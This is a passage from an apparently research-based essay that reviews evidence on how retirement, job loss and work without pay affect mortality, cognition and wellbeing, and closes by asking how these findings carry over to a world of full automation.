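In the United States, by contrast, the rise in deaths at 62 was largest among men who had not finished high school, at about 3%, though the differences between levels of schooling could be due to chance. These men were the most likely to have had hard jobs, and leaving those jobs appears to have caused the additional deaths. So people with little education seem to suffer most from retiring in one country and from continuing to work in another. Job type may predict how strongly retirement affects people, perhaps because those in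 hard jobs are already in worse health, but it does not predict whether retirement helps or harms them.

**Sex** explains less than the Austrian results suggest. In Austria, leaving work early harmed men but not women. But Spain's 1967 rule delayed retirement by similar amounts for men and women, and it increased deaths at ages 60 to 69 by similar amounts for both. After 70, the effect faded for women but persisted for men. The American data are uninformative about women, and several other studies cover only men.

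**The way people leave work** explains more of the pattern. Spain's 1967 rule barred voluntary early retirement, whereas the French and Israeli reforms changed how much people gained by working longer. A bricklayer with a bad back can still leave if early retirement only means a smaller pension, but under a ban he has to keep working or find another way out. Bellés-Obrero and colleagues suggest that this is why the Spanish rule increased deaths and the French reform did not. Partial retirement seems to have protected workers, which supports their explanation. The results for Austrian men also fit, since unemployment is a worse way to leave work than retiring on a pension.

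The American men are again the exception. They chose to stop working at 62 and had a pension, although it was 20 to 25% smaller than it would have been at the full pension age. Their mortality still rose, which suggests that having a choice is not enough to protect people. Perhaps they had not foreseen how retirement would change their habits. The Israeli men are a smaller exception, because they chose to work longer but died sooner after 75.

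Differences in **length of follow-up** may explain some of the conflicting results. Fitzpatrick and Moore measured mortality in the first months after men stop work, while the Spanish researchers counted deaths over a decade, by the end of which nearly everybody had stopped. If stopping work causes a brief rise in the risk of death at whatever age it happens, a man who retires at 65 instead of 62 only postpones that rise to an age when his risk is already higher. Fitzpatrick and Moore's finding would then be correct, but raising the pension age would save lives only if the extra risk lasted for as long as men stayed retired.

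The timing of the Spanish deaths is consistent with this. The 1967 rule raised mortality by 0.4 percentage points between ages 60 and 64, when it kept people at work, and by 0.7 points between 65 and 69, just after most of them had retired. Retiring at 65, rather than working until then, could have caused some of the later deaths. But damage that builds up over years of hard work would produce the same pattern, and a danger that begins only at retirement can't explain the extra deaths before 65.

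The harms can be compared roughly in months of life lost. In Austria, men lost 2.2 months for each year they retired early. In Spain, people lost about four months for each extra year they worked, counting only deaths before 75, and in Israel, men lost nine to twelve months per extra year. Taken literally, these estimates imply that working longer shortens life more than retiring early does. The Israeli estimate would mean that men lost nearly as much life as the extra time they worked, which is hard to reconcile with the French finding of no effect up to age 79.

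Each of the three figures also describes people who changed their plans because of one particular rule. The Norwegian and French results are the better guide to how a moderate change in retirement age affects a whole population's death rate, and that effect is probably very small. They could still conceal harm to a minority, such as Spanish labourers who could not leave at 60 or unmarried American men who did leave at 62. About a tenth of American men retired in the month they turned 62, so a 20% increase in their risk of death raised the overall death rate by only 2%, and detecting that rise required death certificates from the whole country.

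## Pooled results and the channels behind them

Studies of retirement's effects on mood, memory and deaths disagree so often that anyone can cite one to support almost any view of retirement. Meta-analyses make such selective citation harder because they pool the results of many studies by a stated procedure. In two large meta-analyses, estimates of better health outnumber estimates of worse health by more than two to one, but at least half of all estimates show no clear effect.

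### Counting results and averaging them

Filomena and Picchio (2022), in *Retirement and health outcomes in a meta-analytical framework*, collected 308 estimates from 85 articles published between 2000 and 2021. Retirement improved health in 28% of the estimates and worsened it in 12%, and the other 60% were not statistically significant. Been, Knoef and van Mourik (2022), in *The causal effect of retirement on health*, used 576 estimates from 61 studies and accepted only designs that deal with selection, such as those based on pension ages. Retirement improved health in 36% of these estimates and worsened it in 15%, and about half were not significant.

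If retirement never affected anyone's health, about 2.5% of estimates would show a significant improvement and about 2.5% a significant decline. Both actual shares are far higher, so retirement probably helps some people and harms others, though faulty instruments could produce some of this spread.

Counting significant results reveals little about the size of an effect and can miss one altogether. Suppose four studies of equal size each find a gain of 0.10 SD, with a margin of error of 0.14. None of these gains is significant on its own, but averaging them halves the margin to 0.07, which makes the combined gain significant. Filomena and Picchio criticised an early version of the 576-estimate study for relying on counts.

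They averaged effects instead. Because the studies measured health in different units, they converted each result into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

> r = t ÷ √(t² + degrees of freedom)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the sample size. A result with a t of 2 is barely significant in any large sample, but it gives an r of 0.10 with 400 people and only 0.01 with 40,000.

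The researchers also checked for publication bias and found little sign of it. This bias arises when journals prefer striking results, so small studies tend to be published only if they find large effects. After the researchers corrected for it, the average correlation was 0.001, and it differed significantly from zero in only one of five versions of the analysis. By common rules of thumb, a correlation has to reach 0.07 or 0.1 to count as even "small".

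That average may understate how much retirement matters. Studies of deaths and health care had about 290,000 observations on average, compared with about 12,600 for studies of mental health. Larger samples count for more in the average, so it gives much more weight to deaths and health care.

Converting results to correlations also shrinks those that depend on pension ages. Suppose retirement reduces depressive symptoms by 0.13 SD, close to the benefit that Maddock and colleagues found in 20 European countries. In a plain comparison of equal numbers of workers and retirees, this is a correlation of about 0.065. If a pension age moves only 17% of people into retirement, the estimate of the same benefit is much less certain, and the correlation falls to about 0.011. Filomena and Picchio's model predicts a correlation of 0.010 for mental health after retirement at the standard age. Although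 this is close to zero, it is compatible with a modest improvement in mood.

Studies that find harm are also cited more often. In Filomena and Picchio's data, estimates of worse health came from articles averaging 20 citations a year, compared with about 12 for better health and 9 for no clear effect. Neither meta-analysis covers life satisfaction or purpose.

### Mood, memory and deaths

The results vary with the outcome, as Been and colleagues' counts show.

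| Outcome | Estimates | Better | No clear effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated health | 92 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Depression | 93 | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Everyday physical tasks | 56 | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| Memory and thinking | 90 | 19% | 62% | 19% |
| Deaths | 31 | 3% | 87% | 10% |

Been and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between studies to the choice of health measure, especially whether researchers counted deaths, but in their own regressions the type of measure alone explains about 1% of the variation in results, and all the study features together explain about 13%. Studies that find no clear effect on deaths may often have been too small to detect one.

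Economic research up to 2022 broadly found that retirement improves mental health, worsens cognition and leaves mortality unchanged, with large differences between people. Newer work, such as Maddock and colleagues' study, supports the finding on mental health, at least for the early years of retirement.

The claim about cognition is less secure. The recent German reform study fits it, but the 19-country study found a gain in memory, and the counts above are evenly balanced. The main evidence against the mortality claim is the 2025 Spanish research, in which keeping people at work appears to have increased deaths.

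### Relief from job strain

People who retire escape the bad parts of their jobs. *Understanding the effect of retirement on health* (Eibich, 2015) names relief from work-related stress and strain as a key channel to better health, along with longer sleep and more exercise. Eibich compared people on either side of the German pension ages, first on health and then on behaviour that might explain it. This shows what changes when people retire, but it can't prove that the extra sleep, for example, caused the better health.

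In the working-paper version, *Understanding the effect of retirement on health using Regression Discontinuity Design* (Eibich, 2014), retirement raised mental health by about half a standard deviation. When Eibich looked only at people aged 55 to 70, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The improvement in self-rated health roughly halved but remained significant.

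His evidence on strain is thin. He scored people's past occupations for physical and mental demands, and compared the most demanding quarter with the rest. Physical health improved more for people from physically hard jobs. But mental health improved less for people from mentally stressful jobs, the opposite of what we would expect if retirement helped by relieving stress. The pension ages were also weak instruments for these comparisons, with F-statistics of about 1 to 4, below the usual minimum of 10.

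*Working Conditions, Retirement and Health*, from the Max Planck Institute for Social Law and Social Policy, describes a comparison of people in Europe and the United States that used statutory retirement ages as instruments. Retirement improved physical health, especially for people who left poor-quality jobs, but it worsened cognition overall. The Spanish evidence on deaths among workers in dangerous industries is consistent with the finding on physical health.

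### Sleep, exercise, smoking and drinking

Sleep is the clearest change in behaviour. Eibich found that retirement added about 0.8 hours of sleep on weekdays, and workers in his sample had averaged less than seven hours. The share of people who exercised at least once a week rose by 9 percentage points, from about a third, though this result was only borderline significant. Retirees also spent about an extra hour each weekday on repairs and gardening.

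They made 1.4 fewer visits to the doctor every three months; the sample average was 3.5. Their self-rated health improved at the same time, which suggests that they weren't making fewer visits because they were neglecting their health.

They also put on weight, about 1.7 kilograms for someone 1.70 metres tall. Eibich suggests that some of this could be muscle, but they could equally have gained weight because sport and gardening did not replace the exertion of a physical job. His data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

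The evidence on smoking and drinking is weaker. Eibich found no change in smoking, but his margin of error was about 7 percentage points either way, so he could have missed a meaningful change. He cites an American study by Insler in which retirement led people to smoke less. More Germans drank regularly after they retired, although Eibich's paper gives the increase as 12 percentage points in one place and 21 in another. The survey did not record how much they drank.

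### Friends and partners

Jobs give people daily company, and they might become lonelier without it. Eibich found no significant change in the number of close friends, though his estimate was a gain of 1.4 on an average of 4.5. But people can keep the same close friends and see them less, or lose dozens of acquaintances. Older people in rural China socialised less once they had a pension, but neither study isolates the effect of losing colleagues.

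Retirement can also affect a partner's mental health. In the Netherlands, both partners' mental health improved when the man retired. In Japan, husbands' retirement worsened their wives' mental health, a pattern sometimes called "retired husband syndrome". Economists found no such effects on partners in France or Australia. The differences could reflect how couples divide housework or how much time they want to spend together, but these comparisons do not test either explanation.

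Eibich's results suggest that having a retired partner has mixed effects. Retirees whose partner had also retired gained slightly more in physical health but only a little over half as much in mental health. He speculates that couples who retire together lead healthier lives but also argue more. His instruments were much stronger in this comparison than in his comparison of jobs.

### Income

Most people's income falls when they retire, which could offset some of the benefits of leaving work. The main evidence comes from the Dutch reform of 2005, after which even men who had already stopped working received more prescriptions for anxiety or depression.

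Beekers and colleagues found that the rise in prescriptions was significant only among men with above-median wages, who depended more on the private pensions that the government cut. Many of the affected men worked longer, so at 63 they had on average almost €3,000 a year more than men under the old rules, and they still had about €700 more after the state pension age. Prescriptions had already risen at 58, so worry about future income is a more likely cause than actual hardship, although the average includes some men who retired early anyway and received less.

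The reform may have done more serious harm to women with low wages. They were 0.9 percentage points more likely to die, while the difference among better-paid women had almost disappeared by age 70. This finding is as tentative as the overall rise in women's deaths.

### Control over timing

People may also suffer when someone else decides when they retire. The best-known evidence comes from the same Dutch reform. *Shattered Dreams* (Lindeboom, Montizaan and de Grip, 2012) studied men in the public sector born in 1949 or 1950, on either side of the cutoff.

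The Center for Retirement Research's *Depression Up After Pension Benefits Cut* describes a reform that cut the promised pension of men born in 1950 from 70% of pay to 64%. To make up the difference, a man had to save much more or work another 13 months. Two years after the reform took effect, researchers tested more than 5,200 men, all under 60. Of those born in 1950, 5.5% were depressed, compared with 2.8% of those born in 1949. Losing the retirement they had expected made some men depressed years before most of them would have retired.

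Money explains part of this. Lindeboom and colleagues found larger effects among married men whose partners had no pension income, and Beekers and colleagues found a significant rise in prescriptions only among unmarried men. Men in both groups had to rely on a single pension.

Two other findings suggest that the men minded being treated worse than others, as well as being worse off. In the working-paper version, de Grip, Lindeboom and Montizaan (2009) found that the effect was larger for men born closer to the cutoff. A man born on 2 January 1950 lost about as much pension as one born in June, but he had missed the old rules by two days. *Misery loves company*, which studies the same group, found a lasting drop in job satisfaction that was smaller in organisations where more colleagues had also lost out.

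The doubling of depression reported in *Shattered Dreams* may overstate the medical harm. Beekers and colleagues found no significant rise in prescriptions among men in the public sector, the group that paper covers. Both results can be right, because many people who report symptoms in a survey never take medication for them.

Pooled data also suggest that retirement is worse for health when people don't choose it. Filomena and Picchio classed 32 of their estimates as mandatory or involuntary retirement. A quarter of these showed worse health, compared with 11% of the estimates for retirement at the standard age. Their model predicts that involuntary retirement worsens every health measure. But selection may account for part of the difference.

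Filomena and Picchio also report more negative results in studies of postponed retirement. They recorded harm from postponement as a benefit of retiring, so a more negative score means that postponement did less harm. The results therefore do not support their inference that people suffer when they have to keep working.

A recent Danish reform shows that a delay need not do much damage. *Working Longer and Staying Healthy?* (2026), published by the research institute RFBerlin, summarises a comparison of people born within 50 days of 1 July in 1954 and 1955. Those born on or after 1 July in each year had to wait six months longer for early retirement benefits, and their employment was 17 percentage points higher during those six months.

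Over the next two years, they visited their family doctors no more often and took no more painkillers. Their use of antidepressants and heart medicine rose slightly, but the evidence was inconclusive. These reduced-form effects average over everyone subject to the change. Only about one in six people worked longer because of it, so the effect on those who did could be about six times as large.

Antidepressant use rose more among people with routine jobs or little freedom to make decisions, which is consistent with retirement helping people by relieving job strain. RFBerlin suggests that harm was limited because people in poor health could still leave work through disability benefits and other programmes. The share of people receiving public transfers rose by 4 percentage points. RFBerlin also notes that the government announced the change well in advance.

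Advance notice alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with *Shattered Dreams*. The Danish reform dates from 2011, three to six years before it affected these people, while the Dutch men learned of theirs at 55, when most would not retire for at least five years. But the Danes faced a smaller change and had other ways to stop working. The Danish researchers also measured medicine use rather than mood.

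### Who gains and who loses

| Channel | Who gains by retiring | Who loses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job strain | People in hard, routine or poor-quality jobs | People who enjoyed their work, plausibly | Good for physical health, weak for mental health |
| Sleep | Workers who slept too little | No clear group | Good that sleep increases, indirect that it improves health |
| Exercise and weight | People who take up sport or gardening | People whose jobs kept them active, possibly | Moderate |
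| Smoking and drinking | People who quit smoking | People who start drinking heavily | Weak and mixed |
| Social contact | People with friends outside work, plausibly | People who relied on work for company | Weak |
| Income | People with secure pensions, who are spared the worry | People whose expected pension shrinks, and possibly low-paid women | Good for worry, tentative for deaths |
| Partner | Dutch couples when the man retires | Japanese wives when their husbands retire | Mixed between countries |
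| Control over timing | People who can choose when to stop | People forced out, or denied a retirement they were promised | Good for mood, but hard to separate from money and fairness |

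## Leaving work without choosing to, and income without work

People who retire at pension age stop working but keep an income and a respectable place in society. A 45-year-old whose employer closes down loses pay, routine, colleagues and standing all at once, without choosing to. If she then becomes ill or depressed, it is hard to tell which of these losses was responsible.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda gave the best-known account of what people get from a job besides pay. She argued that a job structures their day, puts them in contact with people outside the family, involves them in shared goals, gives them a status and an identity, and keeps them active. She and two colleagues, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, had studied Marienthal, an Austrian town that lost its industry in the depression of the 1930s. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022)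 quotes a woman there who longed to return to her factory job, and not only for the wages, because alone at home "one isn't really alive".

Comparing employed and unemployed people can't test Jahoda's list, because unemployed people usually lack both pay and everything on the list. Researchers need cases in which people lose some of these things and keep others.

### Deaths after mass layoffs

Losing a job can shorten people's lives, though lost earnings may explain more of this than lost work. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, followed men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his employer's workforce had shrunk by at least 30% from its peak. They searched death records up to 2006.

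In the first years after displacement, the men's death rate was 50 to 100% higher than that of similar men who had not lost their jobs this way. Twenty years later it was still 10 to 15% higher. If that difference lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. But few of these men died in any one year. Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 of every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of every 1,000 of the others.

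Employers might have dismissed their least healthy workers first. To test this, the researchers compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including men who kept their jobs, with everyone at stable firms. A mass layoff raised a man's chance of losing his job by about 30 percentage points, so they divided the difference in deaths by 0.3, just as pension studies divide by the jump in the share of people who are retired. The result was close to their main estimate, so selective dismissal is unlikely to explain the deaths.

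Marinescu's inference that joblessness is itself a harm rests on this study, which gives it only weak support because most of the men found other work. Displacement had no significant effect on their employment in the long run, and the time they spent out of work afterwards had no significant effect on their mortality. Their earnings, however, were about 40% lower than expected in the first year and still about 15% lower after eleven years.

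Sullivan and von Wachter estimated how much of the long-run rise in deaths the lower pay could explain. Among the men they studied, those who earned 10% less had a death rate about 5% higher. A lasting pay cut of 15 to 20% would therefore raise the death rate by 7.5 to 10%, which is half to three-quarters of the long-run increase.

That share is probably too high, because poor health can cause low earnings as well as result from them. The researchers cite a study of Swedish lottery winners (Lindahl 2005) in which adjusting for earlier health weakened the link between earnings and mortality by about a third. If the same reduction applies here, lower pay would explain between a third and a half of the increase. Some of the link does seem causal, since deaths also rose more among men whose industry or type of employer made a large pay cut likely, whatever their own health.

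The much larger rise in deaths just after the layoffs is harder to attribute to any one loss, because the men had lost pay, work and security at the same time. Many also changed jobs several times before they settled.

The harm also depended on age. Men who lost their jobs after 60 had a long-run death rate close to normal, unlike younger men. The older men had fewer years of earnings to lose and were closer to a pension and public health insurance. Studies of people near pension age may therefore miss harm that losing a job would do to a younger person.

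These results may overstate the usual effect of a layoff, because the recession of the early 1980s was severe in Pennsylvania. They also cover only men, since few women there had held such stable jobs. The evidence is mixed in Europe, where pay tends to fall less after a layoff and health insurance seldom depends on having a job. Swedish men who lost their jobs had higher death rates for up to four years afterward, but a Finnish study found no increase.

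### Local slumps and cognitive decline

Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner (2026), in *Does Employment Slow Cognitive Decline?*, asked whether Americans' cognition declines faster when they leave work before retirement age. To rule out cases in which people lost their jobs because their memory was failing, they predicted the change in each local area's demand for workers from its initial mix of industries.

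Suppose employment in car-making falls by 20% nationally, while employment in health care grows by 10%. In Town A, 40% of jobs are in car-making and the rest are in health care. In Town B, only 10% are in car-making.

> Town A: 0.4 × (−20%) + 0.6 × 10% = −2%
>
> Town B: 0.1 × (−20%) + 0.9 × 10% = +7%

The prediction uses only national trends and each town's earlier mix of industries, so the health of the town's residents can't influence it. Economists call this prediction a shift-share or Bartik instrument.

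Using interviews from 1996 to 2018, Kouchekinia and colleagues found that falling demand for workers led to lower cognitive scores among men aged 51 to 64. In a column that Naked Capitalism reprinted, they report that the share of men with jobs falls by 18 percentage points between the ages of 51 and 61. Halving that fall would raise the average score by 0.1 SD, about as much as men lose on average over those ten years.

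A gain of 0.1 SD sounds modest, but in this calculation only nine men in every hundred would be working who otherwise would not. If the whole gain went to them, each would gain more than a standard deviation:

> 0.1 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 1.1 SD

This is close to the 1.4 SD loss that Rohwedder and Willis attributed to retirement before other economists accounted for schooling, and it is almost as hard to believe.

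The most likely reason is that a slump also harms people in other ways. When a town's main industry declines, house prices may fall, clinics may close and adult children may move away. Men who still have jobs may worry about losing them. If any of this affects people's memory, the estimate will include that effect and overstate the effect of losing work.

The slump hardly changed whether women or older men in the same places worked, so a fall in their cognitive scores would suggest that something other than lost work was responsible. Kouchekinia and colleagues report that the declines were concentrated among men aged 51 to 64, which mildly supports lost work as the cause. But older men often have pensions, which may also protect them from the slump's other effects. The results also don't show that women's cognition would hold up better than men's without work, because too few women lost work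 because of the slump.

A more direct comparison found almost no effect. In *Late-Career Unemployment and Cognitive Abilities*, Freise, Schmitz and Westphal (2022) matched about 3,000 Europeans who became unemployed between the ages of 50 and 65 with about 19,000 people of the same age, sex and country who had kept working. They followed both groups for up to eight years. The largest difference in word recall was 0.2 words (less than 0.1 SD) about four years after the job loss, and it had disappeared by the sixth year.

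The result was similar for 623 people who lost their jobs because their workplace closed, so it is unlikely that selection was hiding a loss. Depression rose after people became unemployed, but the increase disappeared within two years. Freise and colleagues also found no clear cognitive loss in England or in the United States, where they used the same survey as Kouchekinia and colleagues, so a difference between countries can't explain why the two studies disagree.

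The length of time out of work might explain some of it. Half of the Europeans were unemployed for 1.3 years or less, which may be too short for disuse to matter. But many never worked again, and losing a job raised the probability of retiring by about ten percentage points. Across all the interviews, 42% of people in the unemployed group had jobs, compared with 79% in the comparison group. If having a job raised scores by 1.1 SD, this 37-point gap would have produced a difference of about 0.4 SD, or more than one word. The American estimate is therefore probably too high, unless the harm takes much longer than eight years to appear.

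### The Irish marriage bar

Ireland's marriage bar required women in some jobs to resign when they married. It applied to primary school teachers from 1933 to 1958 and to civil servants from 1956 to 1973. Many banks, utilities and large manufacturers followed the same practice until the government outlawed it in 1977.

Mosca and Wright compared 318 women who had lost a job this way with about 2,200 who had not. The women were 66 on average when nurses gave them four tests of mental speed and attention. In one test, they joined numbered circles in order as fast as they could.

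In an ordinary regression, each year since a woman's last job was associated with a 0.1 to 0.3% worse score, compared with 0.8 to 2.1% for each year of age. Ten years without work therefore corresponded to about one year of ageing, a small effect.

That regression does not use the marriage bar, so selection could still distort it. When Mosca and Wright used the bar as an instrument, two tests showed a slight gain from time out of work and two showed a slight loss, none of them significant. The margins of error were roughly 0.7 to 2% a year in either direction, several times the effect in the regression. The researchers preferred the regression because a statistical test found no conflict between the two methods, but with margins this wide the test had little chance of finding one.

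Women who had faced the bar had been out of work for only 4.8 years longer than other women, because some of them later found new jobs. Mosca and Wright counted the years since each woman's last job, so a woman who resigned in 1965, went back to work in 1985 and retired in 2005 would count as ten years out of work in 2015. Her twenty years at home would not count. If those years had harmed her cognition, this measure could easily miss it.

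Another difficulty is that the bar applied mainly to teaching, clerical and skilled jobs, and the women who got those jobs may have had better cognition to begin with. When Mosca and Wright replaced each woman's own experience of the bar with measures based on when she was born, they reached the same conclusion.

Women who resigned lost their pay and their colleagues, but they probably lost little standing. In 1971 only 7.5% of married women in Ireland were in the labour force, so most people expected women to leave work when they married. Many also had children to look after. The researchers found no strong evidence that raising children or volunteering made up for the lost mental exercise, but they lacked the detailed life histories needed to test this properly.

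### Paid work compared with cash

The study that most clearly separates work from pay is an experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where refugees have no legal right to work. Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 adults to three groups for eight weeks.

| Group | Weekly payment | What people did for it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 taka (about $0.60) | Answered a short weekly survey |
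| Cash | 450 taka (about $5.30) | Answered the same survey |
| Work | 450 taka on average | Answered the survey and worked about three days a week |

Four times a day, the workers recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing, using a sheet of pictures that required no reading. The job took about two and a half hours per working day. The researchers told the workers that the records would help aid organisations provide better services.

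The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06 units, which was not statistically significant. Since the pay was equal, the difference of 0.15 units is the effect of the work. At the start, 78% of people were depressed, and work lowered the rate by ten percentage points. The work group also did better on memory and arithmetic tests than the cash group.

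Life satisfaction was an exception, rising significantly in both groups. Measuring only life satisfaction would have made cash seem much more effective than it was.

Most of the workers seem to have recognised that the job did them good. When the eight weeks ended, about 70% were willing to work another week without pay, and more than half preferred doing so to being paid 200 taka (about $2.50) for answering a short survey.

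Some of the benefits on Jahoda's list mattered more than others. Workers rated their own value to their families higher than people in the cash group did. The difference came almost entirely from men, who felt less valuable to their families when they received cash alone. Women felt more valuable with either work or cash. The researchers suggest that men who see themselves as breadwinners may experience cash as a handout.

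The evidence that contact or routine mattered was weaker. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people in the cash group, and the extra conversations took place on days off. Workers randomly chosen to receive a calendar of their shifts felt no better than the rest. People who had been least busy before the experiment did not gain more, so relief from boredom was probably not the main benefit either. Yet wellbeing fell by about 0.1 SD for each day since a person's last shift, so doing the work seems to have mattered as well as having a job. Most of this evidence is suggestive, because the researchers did not randomise features such as contact or purpose.

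The result might not hold for people with more options. The refugees had fled mass violence and had few other ways to earn respect or fill their time. The job was also light and part-time, and lasted only two months. The experiment gave work to people who had none, and losing a job may hurt more or less than gaining one helps.

### Extra income without a job

Hussam and colleagues say the small effect of cash in the camps is consistent with meta-analyses of cash transfers and mental health. Marinescu argues that extra income doesn't necessarily raise wellbeing in the long run, citing a randomised trial of a guaranteed income by Miller and colleagues (2024). Sullivan and von Wachter, however, describe the Swedish lottery study as evidence that higher income makes people healthier.

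These studies measure the effect of giving people extra money. They do not show what happens when money replaces a job, because lottery winners and people on a guaranteed income can go on working. They also don't show that income is unimportant to people who stop working. The displaced men in Pennsylvania and the Dutch men whose pensions the government cut both seem to have suffered from losing income they had counted on, and such a loss may hurt people more than an unexpected gain helps them.

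### From unemployed to retired

Germans who retire after a long period of unemployment gain a new status, but the rest of their lives stays much the same. They still have no job and just as much free time. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that they became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired. The working-paper version (2011) gives their average life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

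| Before retiring | People | Last interview before retirement | First interview after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2,115 | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Unemployed for at least two years | 696 | 6.12 | 6.47 |

The researchers attribute the gain to the social norm that healthy adults of working age should have a job. An unemployed man of 60 falls short of that norm, and he may well agree with it. Once he is a pensioner, nobody expects him to work. Economists call the satisfaction people get from living up to the norms of their group "identity utility".

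The gain was clearest among men. After adjustment for changes in health, income and family, men with no earlier long spell of unemployment gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from jobs, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. For women, the difference was 0.03 points. The norm may put more pressure on men, which would explain this gap and also fit the results from the refugee camps.

In an article for VoxEU, the researchers argue that lost identity seems to account for most of unemployment's long-term psychological harm, because retirement returned unemployed people's satisfaction to its level before they lost their jobs. The raw averages suggest a smaller role for identity. The satisfaction gap between people who retired from unemployment and those who retired from work shrank from 1.05 points to 0.69 at retirement, so about two-thirds of it remained. Part of the remaining gap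 must come from other differences, since the unemployed group had less education, worse health and lower incomes.

People's income and security changed along with their status. Household income, adjusted for household size, rose by about 6%. A pension is also permanent, so retirees no longer have to worry about benefits or job applications. The researchers adjusted for whether people had been looking for work, and Germans aged 58 or over could, for much of the period, claim unemployment benefits without having to accept job offers. Relief from job-hunting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but greater security could explain some of it.

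Losing status seems to affect how people judge their lives more than how they feel during the day. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021), in *Happiness, Work, and Identity*, report that unemployment lowers life satisfaction but leaves daily mood mostly unaffected. An earlier study by Knabe and colleagues may explain why. Unemployed people felt sadder than employed people when doing similar things, but they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. The refugees are an exception, since work reduced their depression and stress as well. They may have had fewer enjoyable ways to spend a day without work.

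### Whether choice matters by itself

The effect of choice is harder to isolate, because people who have to stop working usually lose something else too. For example, the Austrian men who left work early and died sooner had been unemployed before they received their pensions. The pooled results on involuntary retirement have a similar problem, because poor health often forces people to retire.

Hetschko and colleagues cite five studies in which average life satisfaction did not change when people retired voluntarily. They found the same for people who retired from jobs, but this is little evidence about reluctant retirees. They left out anyone who planned to return to work, about 7% of those who had retired from a job, and these may be the people who minded stopping most. Even among the rest, the average stayed flat while about 31% became more satisfied and 31% less.

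The unemployed Germans show that people can benefit from a retirement they did not choose. Those on means-tested benefits had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. In a summary of the published study, Hetschko and colleagues report that life satisfaction rose even more when outside events caused the retirement. These people had already lost their jobs, so compulsory retirement removed a stigma without taking away any work. A person forced out of a job she enjoys would lose the work and might gain nothing.

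### What people lost or gained in each study

None of these studies follows people of working age who lost their jobs against their will but kept their full income. The table shows how closely each study matches that situation.

| Study | Pay | Activity and contact | Status | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and von Wachter | Cut for many years | Lost, but most men found new jobs | Probably lowered | None | Deaths up 50–100% at first, 10–15% after 20 years |
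| Kouchekinia and colleagues | Lost or at risk | Lost by some men | Probably lowered | Little | Lower cognitive scores in men aged 51–64 |
| Freise and colleagues | Lost, often temporarily | Lost, often for under two years | Probably lowered | Little, and none when workplaces closed | No clear cognitive loss, brief rise in depression |
| Mosca and Wright | Own wage lost | Job lost, often replaced by childcare | Probably kept | None about leaving the job | No clear effect, but imprecise |
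| Hussam and colleagues, work against cash | Equal | Work added | Raised within the family, mainly for men | Accepted an offer | Wellbeing index up 0.15 |
| Hussam and colleagues, cash against control | Raised | Unchanged | Possibly lowered for men | Accepted an offer | No clear change in the index, higher life satisfaction |
| Miller and colleagues, guaranteed income | Raised | Free to keep working | Not isolated | Free to keep working | No assured long-run gain in wellbeing, according to Marinescu |
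| Lindahl, lottery winners | Raised | Free to keep working | Not isolated | Free to keep working | Better health |
| Hetschko and colleagues | Almost unchanged | Unchanged | Restored | Often none | Life satisfaction up about 0.35 points out of 10 |

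## Which findings carry over to full automation

Nobody has studied a society in which people of every age stopped working at once. Any forecast of wellbeing after full automation has to rely on research on other groups, such as Germans in their sixties or men who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania. Pension-age studies are especially hard to generalize from because they measure effects only on people who retire in response to pension-age rules.

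### How the mix of people changes an average

If two populations differ only in their mix of people, a researcher can keep the effect on each type of person and change the shares:

> average effect in the new population = sum, over all types, of (effect on the type × the type's share of the new population)

Suppose that stopping work raises wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations among people who choose to leave and lowers it by 0.4 among people who are forced out.

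| Share leaving by choice | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4 | +0.16 SD |
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.4 | −0.26 SD |

Each type of person reacts the same way in both rows, and only the share who leave work by choice differs. The average effect turns negative when that share falls below 57%, so even a flawless study of the first population would give the wrong sign for the second.

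In research by Heggebø and Elstad, unemployment seemed to harm health less in countries where it was common, according to Hajdu and Hajdu's *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?* (2020). The main reason may have been that when unemployment is high, healthy, highly skilled people lose their jobs too. This raises the average health of the unemployed even if nobody copes any better.

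The formula holds only if the effect on each type stays the same in the new setting. Suppose shame causes 0.3 of the 0.4 SD loss among people who are pushed out in the example, and nobody feels ashamed once nobody works. These people then lose only 0.1 SD, and the average in the second row is −0.02 instead of −0.26.

The formula also needs data on every type. Suppose half of the new population is under 45 and no study covers them, while the older half has an average effect of −0.26 SD. The overall average is then −0.13 SD plus half of the unknown effect on the younger half. If that unknown effect could be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.5 SD, the overall average could be from −0.38 to +0.12 SD, and better studies of retirees would not narrow that range.

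### Age, choice and time

Most people in retirement studies are around 60 or older, with a career behind them and many friends who are also about to stop working. A 30-year-old has neither advantage. After the Pennsylvania layoffs, the long-run harm fell mainly on men under 60. Younger workers may also have less to gain from rest, since they have worked hard for fewer years.

Full automation would take away the choice of whether to stop working, but some people would have chosen to stop anyway. A Swedish survey cited in Oesch and Lipps's *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?* gives a rough guess at their share. About two-thirds of unemployed people said they would work even after a major lottery win. If only the remaining third would leave work gladly, the effects in the invented example average −0.17 SD. However, the respondents lived in a society that expects adults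 to work, and they might answer differently in one that did not.

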